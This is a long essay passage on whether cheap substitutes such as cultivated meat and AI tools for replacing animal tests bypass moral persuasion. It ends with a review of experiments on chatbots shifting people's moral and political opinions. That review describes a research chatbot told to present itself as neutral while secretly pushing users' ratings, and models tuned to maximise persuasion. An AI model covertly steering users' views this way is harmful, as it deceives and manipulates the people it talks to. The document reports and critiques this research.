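### The animals who would have to wait

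Several commenters objected that the animals alive now would suffer so that people could learn the lesson. Subramaniam compared the argument to opposing extra police patrols because fear of arrest does not teach criminals that crime is wrong. Most people would think this uses the victims of crime for a doubtful future benefit. He thought it could be a massive injustice to let factory farming continue, perhaps forever, so that people could end it for the right reasons.

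This objection is very strong because so many animals are killed. Farmers slaughtered around 72 billion land animals in 2018, according to figures that Freitas-Groff and colleagues cite. At that rate, a ten-year delay would add about 720 billion deaths. There is also little sign that a purely moral campaign would succeed, since voters in Denver voted against closing even one slaughterhouse. Fai called the low chance of success the best argument against his own post.

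Another commenter, Mauricio, criticized the method, saying it was just as easy to invent a story with the opposite moral, in which victories through technology inspire later campaigners to be practical, and waiting for moral progress leads them to neglect economic incentives. Fai agreed that such stories were speculative. They came close to agreeing that the two stories roughly cancel out, but Mauricio thought history and psychology better supported a different claim, that lasting moral change is more likely when it is convenient.

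Fai then revised his conclusion and wanted advocates to speed up substitutes and, once these had replaced about 70% to 80% of factory farming, put much more effort into moral and legal campaigns. Few people would depend on factory farming by then, but some of it would remain to be abolished. At the 2018 rate of slaughter, the last 20% would be about 14 billion land animals a year.

He thought horses had never had a period of low dependence because cars replaced them too quickly. That is roughly true of the horses that pulled streetcars, but American farmers took about forty years to give up most of their horses and mules. Humane societies existed throughout and did not campaign against horse labour in that time, so a period of low dependence does not produce a moral campaign by itself. Whaling fits the revised plan better. Campaigners won the moratorium when most people in the countries that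 voted for it no longer needed whale products, and it has lasted.

The plan also assumes that lawmakers will not intervene early, but they began to ban cultivated meat when it had replaced almost nothing. Advocates may therefore have to make a public case for it long before 70%. By contrast, the forum user NunoSempere warned that banning animal farming too early could provoke better-organised opposition.

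Bollard (2025), in *Not inevitable, not impossible*, expresses a similar hope without asking anyone to delay. He argues that the end of factory farming offers "a unique opportunity" to change the course of moral progress because it is neither certain nor hopeless. Even if AI made cultivated meat cheap, advocates would still have to persuade people to eat it and politicians to allow it.

### Kerosene and the taste for flesh

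Two animal advocates resumed the dispute in March 2026. In *Cultivated meat and moral argument*, Hochschartner (2026) denied that supporters of cultivated meat had abandoned the moral case. He borrowed the Marxist idea that a society's "base", meaning its tools, materials and factories, shapes its "superstructure" of laws, religion and art more than the reverse. He thought it obvious that an activist against whaling would have found people more receptive after kerosene became available than before.

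Kerosene can have been at most a distant cause of the moral objection to whaling. Many people began to object only long after kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps, and in the meantime people readily accepted whale oil in margarine.

Cortale (2026), in *A Rebuttal to Jon Hochschartner’s “Cultivated Meat and Moral Argument”*, objects that the comparison is false. Kerosene contains no whale, but cultivated meat starts from animal cells and is still meat. Cortale argues that selling it therefore confirms the belief that eating animals is normal and desirable. Cortale accepts that it could spare a vast number of animals, but expects it to make the moral case harder to argue.

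If Cortale is right, plant-based products should do less moral harm than cultivated meat. The experimental results conflict on this. Harris found a similar effect for both kinds of product, while Freitas-Groff and colleagues found an effect only for cultivated meat. A substitute that contains nothing from animals also doesn't necessarily change how people view them. Cars are such a substitute for horses, and most people still think riding horses is acceptable.

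### Weinberg's technological fix

The worry that engineers might solve a problem without anyone facing its causes is older than the debate about meat. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966), a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how far engineers could get around social problems by turning them into technical ones. He called such solutions technological fixes. He argued that a technical project needs far fewer decisions than social reform, which requires many people to change how they behave.

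One of his examples was the contraceptive coil, which a woman has to decide to use only once, whereas she has to remember the pill every day. He also thought that safer cars would save more lives than lessons in careful driving, and that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders. Not all of these are substitutes, since a safer car makes careless driving less deadly but doesn't end it.

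Weinberg made his most notorious proposal after the riots of August 1965 in Watts, a mostly Black district of Los Angeles. The riots broke out after the police treated a Black motorist harshly. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) describes how, two days after they ended, Weinberg wrote to a White House adviser to suggest giving people in slums air conditioning and television, because riots seemed to happen in hot weather. He later estimated the cost at $40 million for 150,000 homes. In private he admitted that the idea was "superficial and possibly heartless".

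The proposal shows how a bypass can reduce the pressure for reform. The riots forced other Americans to pay attention to racism and poverty, and cooler homes might have quietened the protest while leaving both in place. Meat substitutes differ because farm animals cannot protest, and a successful substitute would remove the cause of their suffering, not just a symptom.

Critics objected to technological fixes in general for several reasons. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted that polio vaccine and safer cars were sensible because they served values people already held. But they thought Weinberg overlooked the social structure behind poverty. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that a fix looks reasonable only because its supporters have defined the problem narrowly. Others worried that fixes gave power to experts and left the public out of the decision, a criticism Johnston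 largely shares. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have unforeseen effects and have gone wrong more often than technical ones. Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, lists the sociologist Amitai Etzioni among those who defended using technology to treat the symptoms of social problems.

Weinberg acknowledged more limits to technological fixes than his reputation suggests. He wrote that they tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that a large enough disturbance can undo them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. He concluded that technology would never replace social reform but could give it more time, which is close to Fai's revised plan. The danger is that people won't use that time. Weinberg once suggested cigarette filters as an easier answer than persuading people to stop smoking. Filters did little to make smoking safer, but they reassured many smokers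 who might otherwise have quit.

### What deliberation is for

How much it matters that a substitute bypasses moral deliberation depends on why deliberation is valuable. One answer is that it leads people to better beliefs, which they can apply to victims nobody has thought of yet. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* makes the long-term case for helping animals depend partly on moral concern eventually reaching all sentient beings, perhaps including artificial ones.

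But a practice can end through persuasion without most people thinking very hard. Many Dissenters opposed slavery because they feared that God would punish England. Companies switched to cage-free eggs partly to avoid bad publicity. Hochschartner makes the same point about protests outside fur shops, which pressure the owner instead of trying to change the owner's mind. A fair comparison would therefore set substitution against real campaigns, in which a minority deliberates and many others go along.

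Deliberation might also make change last. The Prindle Institute's *A Question of Motivation* warns that if moral change depends on the market, it may disappear when the market changes. Dello-Iacovo expects people who give up meat for ethical reasons to stay off it longer than those who give it up for health or the environment. He cites a survey of the reasons that current and former vegetarians and vegans gave.

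| Reason | Former vegetarians and vegans | Current vegetarians and vegans |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 58% | 69% |
| Animal protection | 27% | 68% |
| Environment | 22% | 59% |

Health looks like a weak reason to continue. But concern for the environment separates the two groups about as well as concern for animals, so the survey supports only part of his claim. People who stay vegetarian may also collect more reasons over time, as Leenaert argues.

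Finally, people may value deliberation for its own sake. The Prindle Institute appeals to Socrates' ideal of an examined life and to what John Stuart Mill called an internal sanction, which it explains as doing good because one recognises that it is good. On this view, a society that becomes kind by accident has missed something, even if its kindness lasts for ever. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to delay a substitute, because animals would suffer during the delay while humans gained self-knowledge. People who care about deliberation could still start by deliberating about the uses of animals that cheaper meat would not affect.

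## AI and substitutes, 2025 and 2026: cultivated meat and animal testing

Advocates who argue over whether cheap cultivated meat would bypass moral deliberation assume that someone will make it cheap. Many people who follow AI expect it to do this, and some conclude that nobody needs to worry about farm animals in the meantime. So far AI has done little for cultivated meat. It has a more definite role in the plans to replace laboratory animals that the American and British governments each published in 2025.

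### Nine obstacles to cultivated meat

*AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a study for Rethink Priorities, assesses what AI could do for the industry over about five years, assuming that AGI does not arrive in that time. Moulange and McAuliffe read research papers, industry reports and news, attended a conference and interviewed five people who work in the field or study it. Specialists then checked a draft. They did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed some uses of AI. Moulange and McAuliffe defined AI broadly, including statistical methods for planning experiments, chatbots and systems that run laboratory equipment.

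The table gives their judgements, as of April 2026, on nine obstacles.

| Obstacle | Is AI already helping? | Could it help within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing cell lines and growth media | Partially | Yes |
| Making the science work at scale | Partially | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Partially | Partially |
| Cost of factories and equipment | No | Unclear, probably not |
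| Slow regulators | Partially | Partially |
| Political bans | No | Probably not |
| Consumer distrust | No | Unclear |
| Lack of investment | No | Unclear, probably not |

AI helps most with growth media, the liquids that feed the cells. Companies used to rely on serum from the blood of unborn calves, which is expensive and varies from batch to batch. At least six companies now have approval for products made without serum. But each type of cell usually needs its own recipe, and finding one can mean testing thousands. If a company can run only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments, a model can pick the 100 likely to be most informative. Multus, which develops growth media, runs thousands of experiments in parallel and feeds the results back into its model. Hoxton Farms, which grows animal fat, built a model that estimates the number of cells from ordinary images, so workers don't have to add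 dyes that can interfere with growth.

Companies also need cell lines that keep dividing without animal ingredients while floating freely in liquid, and AI could help engineer them. Protein-design programs could improve growth factors, the proteins that stimulate cells to multiply, some of which break down quickly when warm. Moulange and McAuliffe found no published case of a cultivated meat company using AI for either purpose.

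Scaling up is hard because oxygen spreads unevenly in a large vessel, and stirring hard enough to mix the liquid can tear animal cells apart. Engineers can test changes on a "digital twin", a computer model of the vessel and its cells, before paying for a real run. Gourmey, which grows bird cells, has built one with the firm DeepLife and says the model already informs commercial production.

The most striking savings on equipment seem to have little to do with AI. Meatly tested a 320-litre vessel that cost £12,500, when a typical one can cost £250,000. Vow hired former SpaceX engineers and built its 20,000-litre vessel for less than $1 million. Moulange and McAuliffe attribute such savings to decisions about materials and sterilisation. They also have little evidence that AI explains the falling price of growth media. Companies still have to finance their factories, and AI doesn't solve that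 problem. Believer Meats had American approval and a plant able to make 12,000 tonnes a year, but it went bankrupt at the end of 2025, allegedly owing its builders $34 million.

At a conference in March 2026, leaders of cultivated meat companies were asked to choose between faster approval, a 100,000-litre vessel and a huge fall in the cost of growth media. Most chose faster approval. Moulange and McAuliffe guess that AI could cut six to twelve months from the approval process, which takes about two and a half years. Their estimate assumes that AI would halve both the time companies spend on applications and the time officials spend reviewing the evidence, an assumption they consider optimistic.

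AI can do least about the bans and consumers' distrust. Campaigners could use language models to spot hostile bills early or to test messages, but so could the meat industry. The European Union could still refuse approval, since four member states that together have more than 35% of its population can block it. Italy, Austria and France, which wrote a joint statement of concern in 2024, together have about 30%.

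### Why better models may not be enough

According to Moulange and McAuliffe, the main limit on AI in cultivated meat is a shortage of data. Somebody has to grow cells in many different liquids and vessels, at great expense, before a model can learn which combinations work. Companies that have done this treat the results as trade secrets, so newcomers probably repeat mistakes others have already made. Results from one company's equipment may also not hold in another's. Several specialists told Moulange and McAuliffe that the modelling would often be fairly simple if the data were public.

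They therefore advise donors to pay for open data before paying for new models. The advice is sensible, but they acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how much the shortage holds companies back. Employees were reluctant to discuss AI with them, which could mean that companies use it heavily in secret or hardly use it.

More capable AI might also produce the missing data. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026), a forum post about "transformative" AI, argues that this research suits automation. The cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, so an automated laboratory could run many rounds of experiments quickly. Researchers can also work on growth media, vessels and the structure of the meat in parallel. The post estimates a more than 20% chance that AI will deliver a technical plan for competitive cultivated meat within about 15 years. Producers would still have to build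 enough vessels to carry out the plan. By one estimate, making just 0.3% of the world's meat this way in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current vessel capacity, unless cells become more productive.

### What AGI would have to solve

For AGI to replace farmed meat with cultivated meat, all of the following would have to happen:

- whoever controls AGI, or the AGI itself, gives the problem enough attention
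- it solves the remaining science, including whole cuts such as steak
- manufacturers build enough capacity at an affordable cost
- regulators move much faster, or stop being an obstacle
- governments reverse their bans
- consumers choose the product
- all this happens together, and soon enough to prevent farming from becoming more entrenched

The last condition matters because people usually eat more meat as they get richer. If AGI raises incomes years before cultivated meat is in the shops, farmers will expand production to meet the demand.

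A chain of likely steps can have an unlikely end. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for regulators, 40% for the bans and 70% for consumers. If these are independent, the chance that all five work out is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, before counting the first and last conditions.

But the steps are not independent. Good science makes manufacturing easier, and a government that sees its neighbours gaining jobs from cultivated meat may drop its ban. If the steps were as closely linked as possible, so that the least likely one never succeeded without the others, the answer would be 40%. But a product that seriously threatens farmers may provoke more bans, which could push the answer below 11%. The five guesses are compatible with any answer from 0% to 40%. Multiplying also assumes that each step is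 settled once, but legislators can ban a product, repeal the ban and pass it again.

A deeper objection is that the list allows for changes in technology but not in anything else. An AI that could do most intellectual work cheaply, in any number of copies, would also transform employment and government. It makes little sense to ask how long today's food regulators would take if AI had replaced most of their staff. Institutional change is hard to predict, but assuming that institutions will stay the same is probably a bad prediction.

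The best defence of the list is that some institutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Voters may insist that a human approve new foods long after a machine could do it better, and people may still want the food they grew up with however rich they become. This is plausible for the first years after AGI but much less so for later decades. The list is most useful for showing where AGI's help would be indirect. AGI could meet the second condition and much of the third by improving the cells and production equipment, but the bans and consumers' choices depend on what people want.

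*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* starts from a much more sceptical position but reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that a few deadly accidents will lead to strict regulation of AI, as happened with nuclear power, which still supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity. It also argues that even if AI made cultivated meat as cheap as chicken, somebody would still have to persuade regulators, restaurants and the state of Florida to accept it.

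### Cheaper meat of both kinds

AI can also cut the cost of conventional meat. Cargill, one of the largest meat companies, uses cameras and image-recognition software on its processing lines to find meat that workers have left on the bone. Rethink Priorities notes that conventional producers have far more data, money and equipment than cultivated meat companies, and can use the same tools. It suspects, but cannot demonstrate, that AI will still help cultivated meat more, because young industries have more unsolved problems and there are physical limits to how efficiently live animals can be raised. It expects exceptions in fish farming and in species that nobody can yet farm profitably. In those cases, AI could cause a rebound like the one in whaling, when better ships and harpoons let whalers catch the fastest whales.

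The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, guessed in 2026 that there was an 80% chance of someone developing cultivated meat that could replace farmed meat, and a 70% chance that it would then displace factory farming:

0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

A reply, *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, accepted the 80% but put the chance of adoption at 40%:

0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32

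The first estimate therefore puts the chance that cultivated meat will end factory farming at slightly over half, and the second puts it at about one in three. Both second factors are guesses, and the reply calls its own "very vibesy". They also measure slightly different things, because the 40% is the chance that cultivated meat, or something else made without living animals, becomes the majority of meat production, which could happen while billions of animals remained on farms. The reply is therefore more pessimistic about ending factory farming than the two percentages suggest. The reply also assumes that humans as we know them still exist.

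Both writers start from the same survey, in which only about 13% of people in the United States and Britain said they would prefer cultivated meat to ordinary meat. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't treat this as a firm forecast, because people tend to trust a technology more once it exists. Few people saw much use for a computer before they had one. In reply, the other writer doubts that familiarity will be enough, because price is likely to stop mattering.

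The reply's argument is that the advances expected to make cultivated meat possible would also help chicken farmers. These advances are robots that run factories, cheap equipment and AI that is far better at biology than people are now. Robots could also build and run chicken sheds, and breeders could use the same biology to produce healthier or faster-growing birds. Both kinds of meat would then cost little more than the crops that feed the animals or the cells. If a millionaire can buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10 or of cultivated meat for $10.25, the 25 cents will not affect the choice.

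In the gap model, suppose a household would pay up to $100 a year to keep eating meat from animals because it seems more natural. If cultivated meat saves the household $500 a year, the gap is $100 minus $500, or −$400, and it switches without any moral concern. If both prices then fall by 99%, the saving shrinks to $5, the gap becomes $95 and the household switches back. Abundance would weaken the wish to save money that led streetcar companies to replace their horses.

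The forecast that the two kinds of meat will cost about the same can be disputed. According to a calculation in the discussion of *Cultivating hope*, a chicken turns only about a third of the protein in its feed into edible protein. Cultivated cells don't need to grow bones or feathers, so the lowest possible cost of cultivated meat might be about a third of the cost of chicken. According to the reply to Bentham's Bulldog, cultivated beef may one day be cheaper than beef from cattle, but a similar advantage is doubtful for shrimp, which need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they grow. Even a threefold difference would hardly matter to someone choosing between paying $10 and $3.33 a year.

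A better objection is that companies, rather than shoppers, may make the choice. Streetcar companies, not their passengers, decided to give up horses. Meat companies could similarly prefer growing meat in steel vessels to raising animals in sheds, because it would avoid bird flu and the need for slaughterhouses. In the discussion of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, Friedrich made a related point to consumers, that cultivated meat would be free of salmonella and drug residues. The author replied that AI good enough to make cultivated meat cheap would probably solve most of these problems on farms too, and that claims about cleanliness have not persuaded many people so far.

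If price stops mattering, people choose by preference, which includes moral concern. A household that would give up $100 worth of naturalness to avoid harming animals would choose cultivated meat at any income. In the reply's scenario, substitution puts the two products on equal terms, but people must still be persuaded to choose cultivated meat. Bentham's Bulldog leaves surprisingly little room for persuasion alone to end factory farming. He puts the chance that it eventually ends by any route at about 60%, only four points above his figure for cultivated meat.

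### Would anyone still bother to farm?

Some people who work on AI safety think both estimates are far too low, because they expect farming to seem pointless in a transformed economy. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* quotes Matt Reardon at length. He argues that a civilisation able to settle other planets could use matter and energy in much more rewarding ways than making those planets habitable for people who eat meat, and that keeping animal farms would take a "pathological obsession" with tradition.

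A commenter made the same point with a business example. A company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots that tolerate the heat and think faster than humans, rather than spend a fortune making the planet fit for human miners. Those robots would not eat meat. On this view, biological humans might survive much as the Amish do today, living in their own way with little influence on the wider economy. Farms would make up a shrinking share of that economy if nearly all the growth happened elsewhere.

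The argument is strongest for other planets and weaker for Earth, where billions of people already eat meat and could afford more of it. The same commenter noted that American ports have had to pay dock workers whose jobs machines had taken over, so rules can keep people in places where they are no longer useful. Another thought that if machines left Earth to biological humans, farming here could go on for centuries. The reply's main answer to Reardon is that "efficient" depends on what people want. People already pay for meat because they like it, even though raising animals is a wasteful way to turn soybeans into food.

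These positions differ mostly over who will make the decisions. If the decision-makers are much like people alive now, current tastes are relevant evidence and 40% is a reasonable guess. But surveys about burgers are almost useless for predicting what digital minds, or people greatly changed by technology, would choose. Animal campaigners and people who work on AI safety tend to imagine different futures, and each group has a motive to believe that its own work matters more.

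### Automated farms and kinder ones

If animal farms survive, AI will change how they treat animals. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* describes an interview in which Lewis Bollard warned that better technology could lead to "ever more intensive" farming. A system that detects illness early could let farmers crowd more animals together, as vaccines and antibiotics did, because a sick bird would no longer endanger the whole flock.

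The critic who put adoption at 40% also makes the hopeful case. Farmers treat animals badly mainly because treating them well costs money, and that cost becomes easier to bear as people get richer. If giving animals a decent life added $500 a year to a household's food bill, that would be 1% of an income of $50,000 but only 0.05% of an income of $1 million. Many people already say they care about farm animals, so they might pay this without any change in their values. Cameras and software could then check conditions in every shed, whereas the laws on climbing boys failed for decades partly because magistrates could not get the evidence to convict. The critic thinks some animals might even have lives worth living.

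The weakness in this case is that farmers often don't make cheap improvements that are already available. The critic concedes this, and is unsure whether competition would still push producers to skip improvements that cost very little. The campaigns for cage-free eggs suggest that it would, unless laws or large buyers set the standard. Kinder farms would therefore also depend on persuasion, though campaigners would have less to ask of people.

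### Animal testing: the American plan

AI has gone further as a substitute for laboratory animals, largely because regulators want it. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to reduce animal tests of new drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to one target in the body. The plan encourages companies to submit toxicity predictions from AI models and results from tests on organoids, small imitations of organs grown from human cells. The agency also offered faster reviews to companies with strong results from such methods.

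One reason to replace these tests is that they predict human reactions poorly. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a progress report, states that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved. In 2006 six healthy volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412, which had caused no harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the dose. Within minutes all six had a violent immune reaction that led to multiple organ failure. The monkeys had not reacted this way because the drug's target works differently in them. Laboratories have since developed tests on human blood and immune cells that can predict such reactions, so for this danger they work better than animal tests.

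Animals are also expensive. A typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million. That is only about 1% of the $650 million to $750 million cost of developing the drug. Companies stand to gain much more from avoiding delays and failed drugs.

By April 2026 the agency said it had met its first-year goals. Its main steps differ a good deal in what they do for animals.

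| Date | Step | Effect on the use of animals |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Draft guidance on testing monoclonal antibodies | Companies can often replace six-month primate studies with three-month ones, and sometimes skip them |
| December 2025 | Approval of AIM-NASH, the first AI tool to qualify for use in drug development | None directly, since it helps to score liver samples from human patients |
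| March 2026 | Draft guidance on proving that new methods work | Indirect: companies know what evidence to provide |
| March 2026 | New advice on testing for bacterial toxins | Companies can more easily use a laboratory-made reagent instead of one from horseshoe crab blood |

The first AI tool in the programme therefore replaced no animal test. The FDA expects the antibody guidance to spare hundreds of primates a year, mostly through shorter studies and a wider range of evidence. It also says that more than a million horseshoe crabs will be saved each year, though the new advice lets companies switch but doesn't require them to. The agency is still planning a system to count the animals drug companies use, so nobody can yet measure the overall effect.

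NAVS (2026), an American group that campaigns against animal experiments, objects that the plan covers only drug safety tests and sets no firm date for ending any particular test. Scientists quoted in RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026) are more positive, but they expect that it will be difficult to extend the new methods and get other countries to accept them. A company that sells a drug worldwide has to satisfy the strictest regulator. Regulators have accepted alternatives to animal tests for some questions, such as whether a substance causes skin allergies, but they have none for others, including harm to a developing foetus and the effects of taking a drug for years.

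### The British plan

The UK Government's *Replacing animals in science*, published in November 2025, is broader, covering basic research and chemicals as well as drugs. It aims to end the use of animals "in all but exceptional circumstances". Ministers promised £30 million for a research hub that would bring together AI, genetics and human cell models by the end of 2026, and a national centre to check whether new methods are reliable. Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests 'push too hard', scientists warn* puts the total funding at £75 million.

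Some computer models already outperform animal tests. Researchers at Oxford and the drug company Janssen simulated the effects of 62 drugs and other compounds on 1,213 virtual heart cells. Their model predicted dangerous heart rhythms in humans with 89% accuracy, while earlier animal studies reached at most 75%. Unilever and an American government group built a statistical model from data on more than 400 chemicals to predict skin allergies, and international test guidelines now accept it. Unlike a chatbot or an AI scientist, each model makes one narrow kind of prediction, using data that researchers had already collected. Most cultivated meat companies lack such data.

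Such models can replace only some animal experiments. British scientists carried out 2.64 million procedures on animals in 2024, the fewest since 2001. Regulatory toxicity tests accounted for 156,900 of them, or about 6%. Nearly half of all procedures involved breeding genetically altered animals, mostly mice and fish. Much of the rest was basic research into questions, such as how a brain develops, that cannot be answered from data on toxic chemicals.

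Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute told Times Higher Education that nobody can say with confidence when AI will replace animals in studies of how a body absorbs and breaks down a drug over time. Experts in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The long road to replacing animals in pharmaceutical research* warn that ending animal use completely may be impossible. The government accepts that some animal research will continue.

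### Who asked for the substitutes?

Moral objections to animal experiments are much older than the technology that might end them, and they helped to get it funded. A British law of 1986 allows scientists to use animals only where no alternative exists. After a House of Lords committee called for more investment in alternatives, Britain set up a national centre to develop them. The centre has funded nearly 550 projects and research awards since 2004. The governing Labour Party promised in its manifesto to work towards phasing out animal testing. The RSPCA, the charity that Martin and Wilberforce helped to found, said that the new plan includes many measures it had long called for (RSPCA, 2025).

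The US Congress had pressed for tests that better reflect human biology. *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that a December 2022 law put cell tests and computer models alongside animal tests as evidence companies can submit before trying a drug on people. When the FDA announced its plan to reduce animal testing, its commissioner called the plan "a win-win for public health and ethics".

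The chimney brush is a closer parallel than kerosene, since nobody drilled for petroleum to spare whales. Reformers subsidised the brush and offered prizes for it because they wanted to spare the boys who climbed chimneys. In both cases persuasion came first and created demand for a substitute, which then made stronger rules easier to accept. Britain's 1998 ban on testing cosmetics on animals followed the same course. Ministers could impose it partly because some alternatives were ready and scientists already knew most of the ingredients well.

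But moral pressure is only part of the explanation. Drug companies would pay for better predictions even if they did not care about monkeys. ThePrint's *From eating meat to animal testing in labs, technology can help us* describes Javelin Biotech, which builds chips containing human cells. The company started with questions that scientists cannot answer well with animal tests and hopes eventually to replace all such tests, although its founders did not set it up to save animals. Without campaigners, such firms might still have replaced the animal tests that work worst. But they would have had less reason to replace those that work well, and scientists would have had no legal duty to use the alternatives.

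That duty gives a new substitute an unusual advantage. Once regulators accept an alternative, a British scientist who keeps using animals for the same purpose is breaking the law, and Parliament does not need to vote again. A company that perfected cultivated meat in 2027 would get no such help, and some American states would prohibit it from selling the product. But the duty works only if the people who approve experiments know which alternatives exist, and the Rawle Report, a 2023 review of British practice, found that they often did not.

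## AI and persuasion, 2024 to 2026: experiments on moral and political opinion

Moral objections to animal testing helped attract funding for alternatives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT might now strengthen or weaken such objections directly, because people discuss moral questions with them. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much a short conversation with a language model, the kind of AI behind these chatbots, can change someone's opinion.

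The best-known early result concerned factual beliefs rather than moral ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to talk with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model responded to the evidence each person gave. On average, participants' confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the change lasted at least two months. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises a later experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which the effect held whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI. But in 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

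### Pushing moral ratings up and down

Two studies from April 2026 tested moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act. For the other four, the control condition, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

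The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but it argued for leniency if someone rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they rated it below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The instructions also told it never to reveal which way it was pushing.

The average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition barely changed during the session. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

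The direction depended only on the number a person had just given, so the same participant could become harsher on the teacher and more lenient on the manager. The experiment is evidence of influence, but it gives no reason to think anyone's moral judgement improved.

Teng and colleagues' claim that the effects strengthened over the two weeks is doubtful, because neither change after the session was statistically significant. Control ratings also fell by 0.20 points between the first rating and the follow-up, so the effect of arguing for leniency, compared with the control condition, was 0.47 points both times.

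A more serious weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same thing again. The researchers checked for this and found no drift within the session, but control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly by the follow-up, so some of the lasting change might have happened without the chatbot. Five minutes of careful thought about an act might also moderate an extreme rating, whatever the chatbot says, and nobody in the control condition spent that time on the act. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued about each act would have dealt with both problems.

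Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. These similar impressions are weak evidence for that conclusion, because someone can notice a slant and still like the chatbot.

### Rules or consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people reason about many cases. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produces the best overall consequences.

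To measure the effect they used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm brings a greater benefit, so rules and consequences point in opposite directions. In the other ten the benefit is too small, so both count against the act. Suppose someone rejects the harm in a share *I* of the conflicting dilemmas and a share *C* of the others. The standard method then calculates two scores:

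*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

*U* measures attention to consequences and *D* measures attachment to rules. A person who rejects the harm in five of ten conflicting dilemmas and nine of ten others has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. The conflicting dilemmas alone would not show whether someone who accepts harm cares about consequences or just doesn't mind harm.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, judging each case after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. On a standardised scale, the rules chatbot raised people's rule score from −0.23 to 0.60, and it was still 0.37 in the final session. The consequences chatbot raised the consequence score from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was still 0.44 in the final session. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other score.

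This experiment had no control group without AI, so it compared participants' answers with their own earlier answers and with those of people who used the other chatbot. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group who answered the dilemmas alone. It found similar immediate effects. The main text does not report whether participants noticed that their chatbot favoured one kind of reasoning.

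Lyu and colleagues interpret the two-week result as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers. Their second experiment offers better evidence of a wider effect. After the dilemmas, participants considered 11 policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The statistical analysis linked the rise in rule-based thinking to less willingness to vote for each of the 11, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The consequences chatbot had no such effect.

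These figures assume that the change in moral thinking, rather than something else about the conversation, altered people's views of the policies. If so, the pattern is striking, because the policies included causes of both the left and the right. All the policies were new, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing wrong by acting than by not acting. A chatbot that stressed moral rules might therefore make people warier of any reform, even a ban on a cruel practice, though nobody has tested that.

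### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The experiments on political opinion are far larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a chatbot. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in the control group.

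Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more. In one method, the researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

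The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than the bare instruction, and so was deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's experiences and listen without judging.

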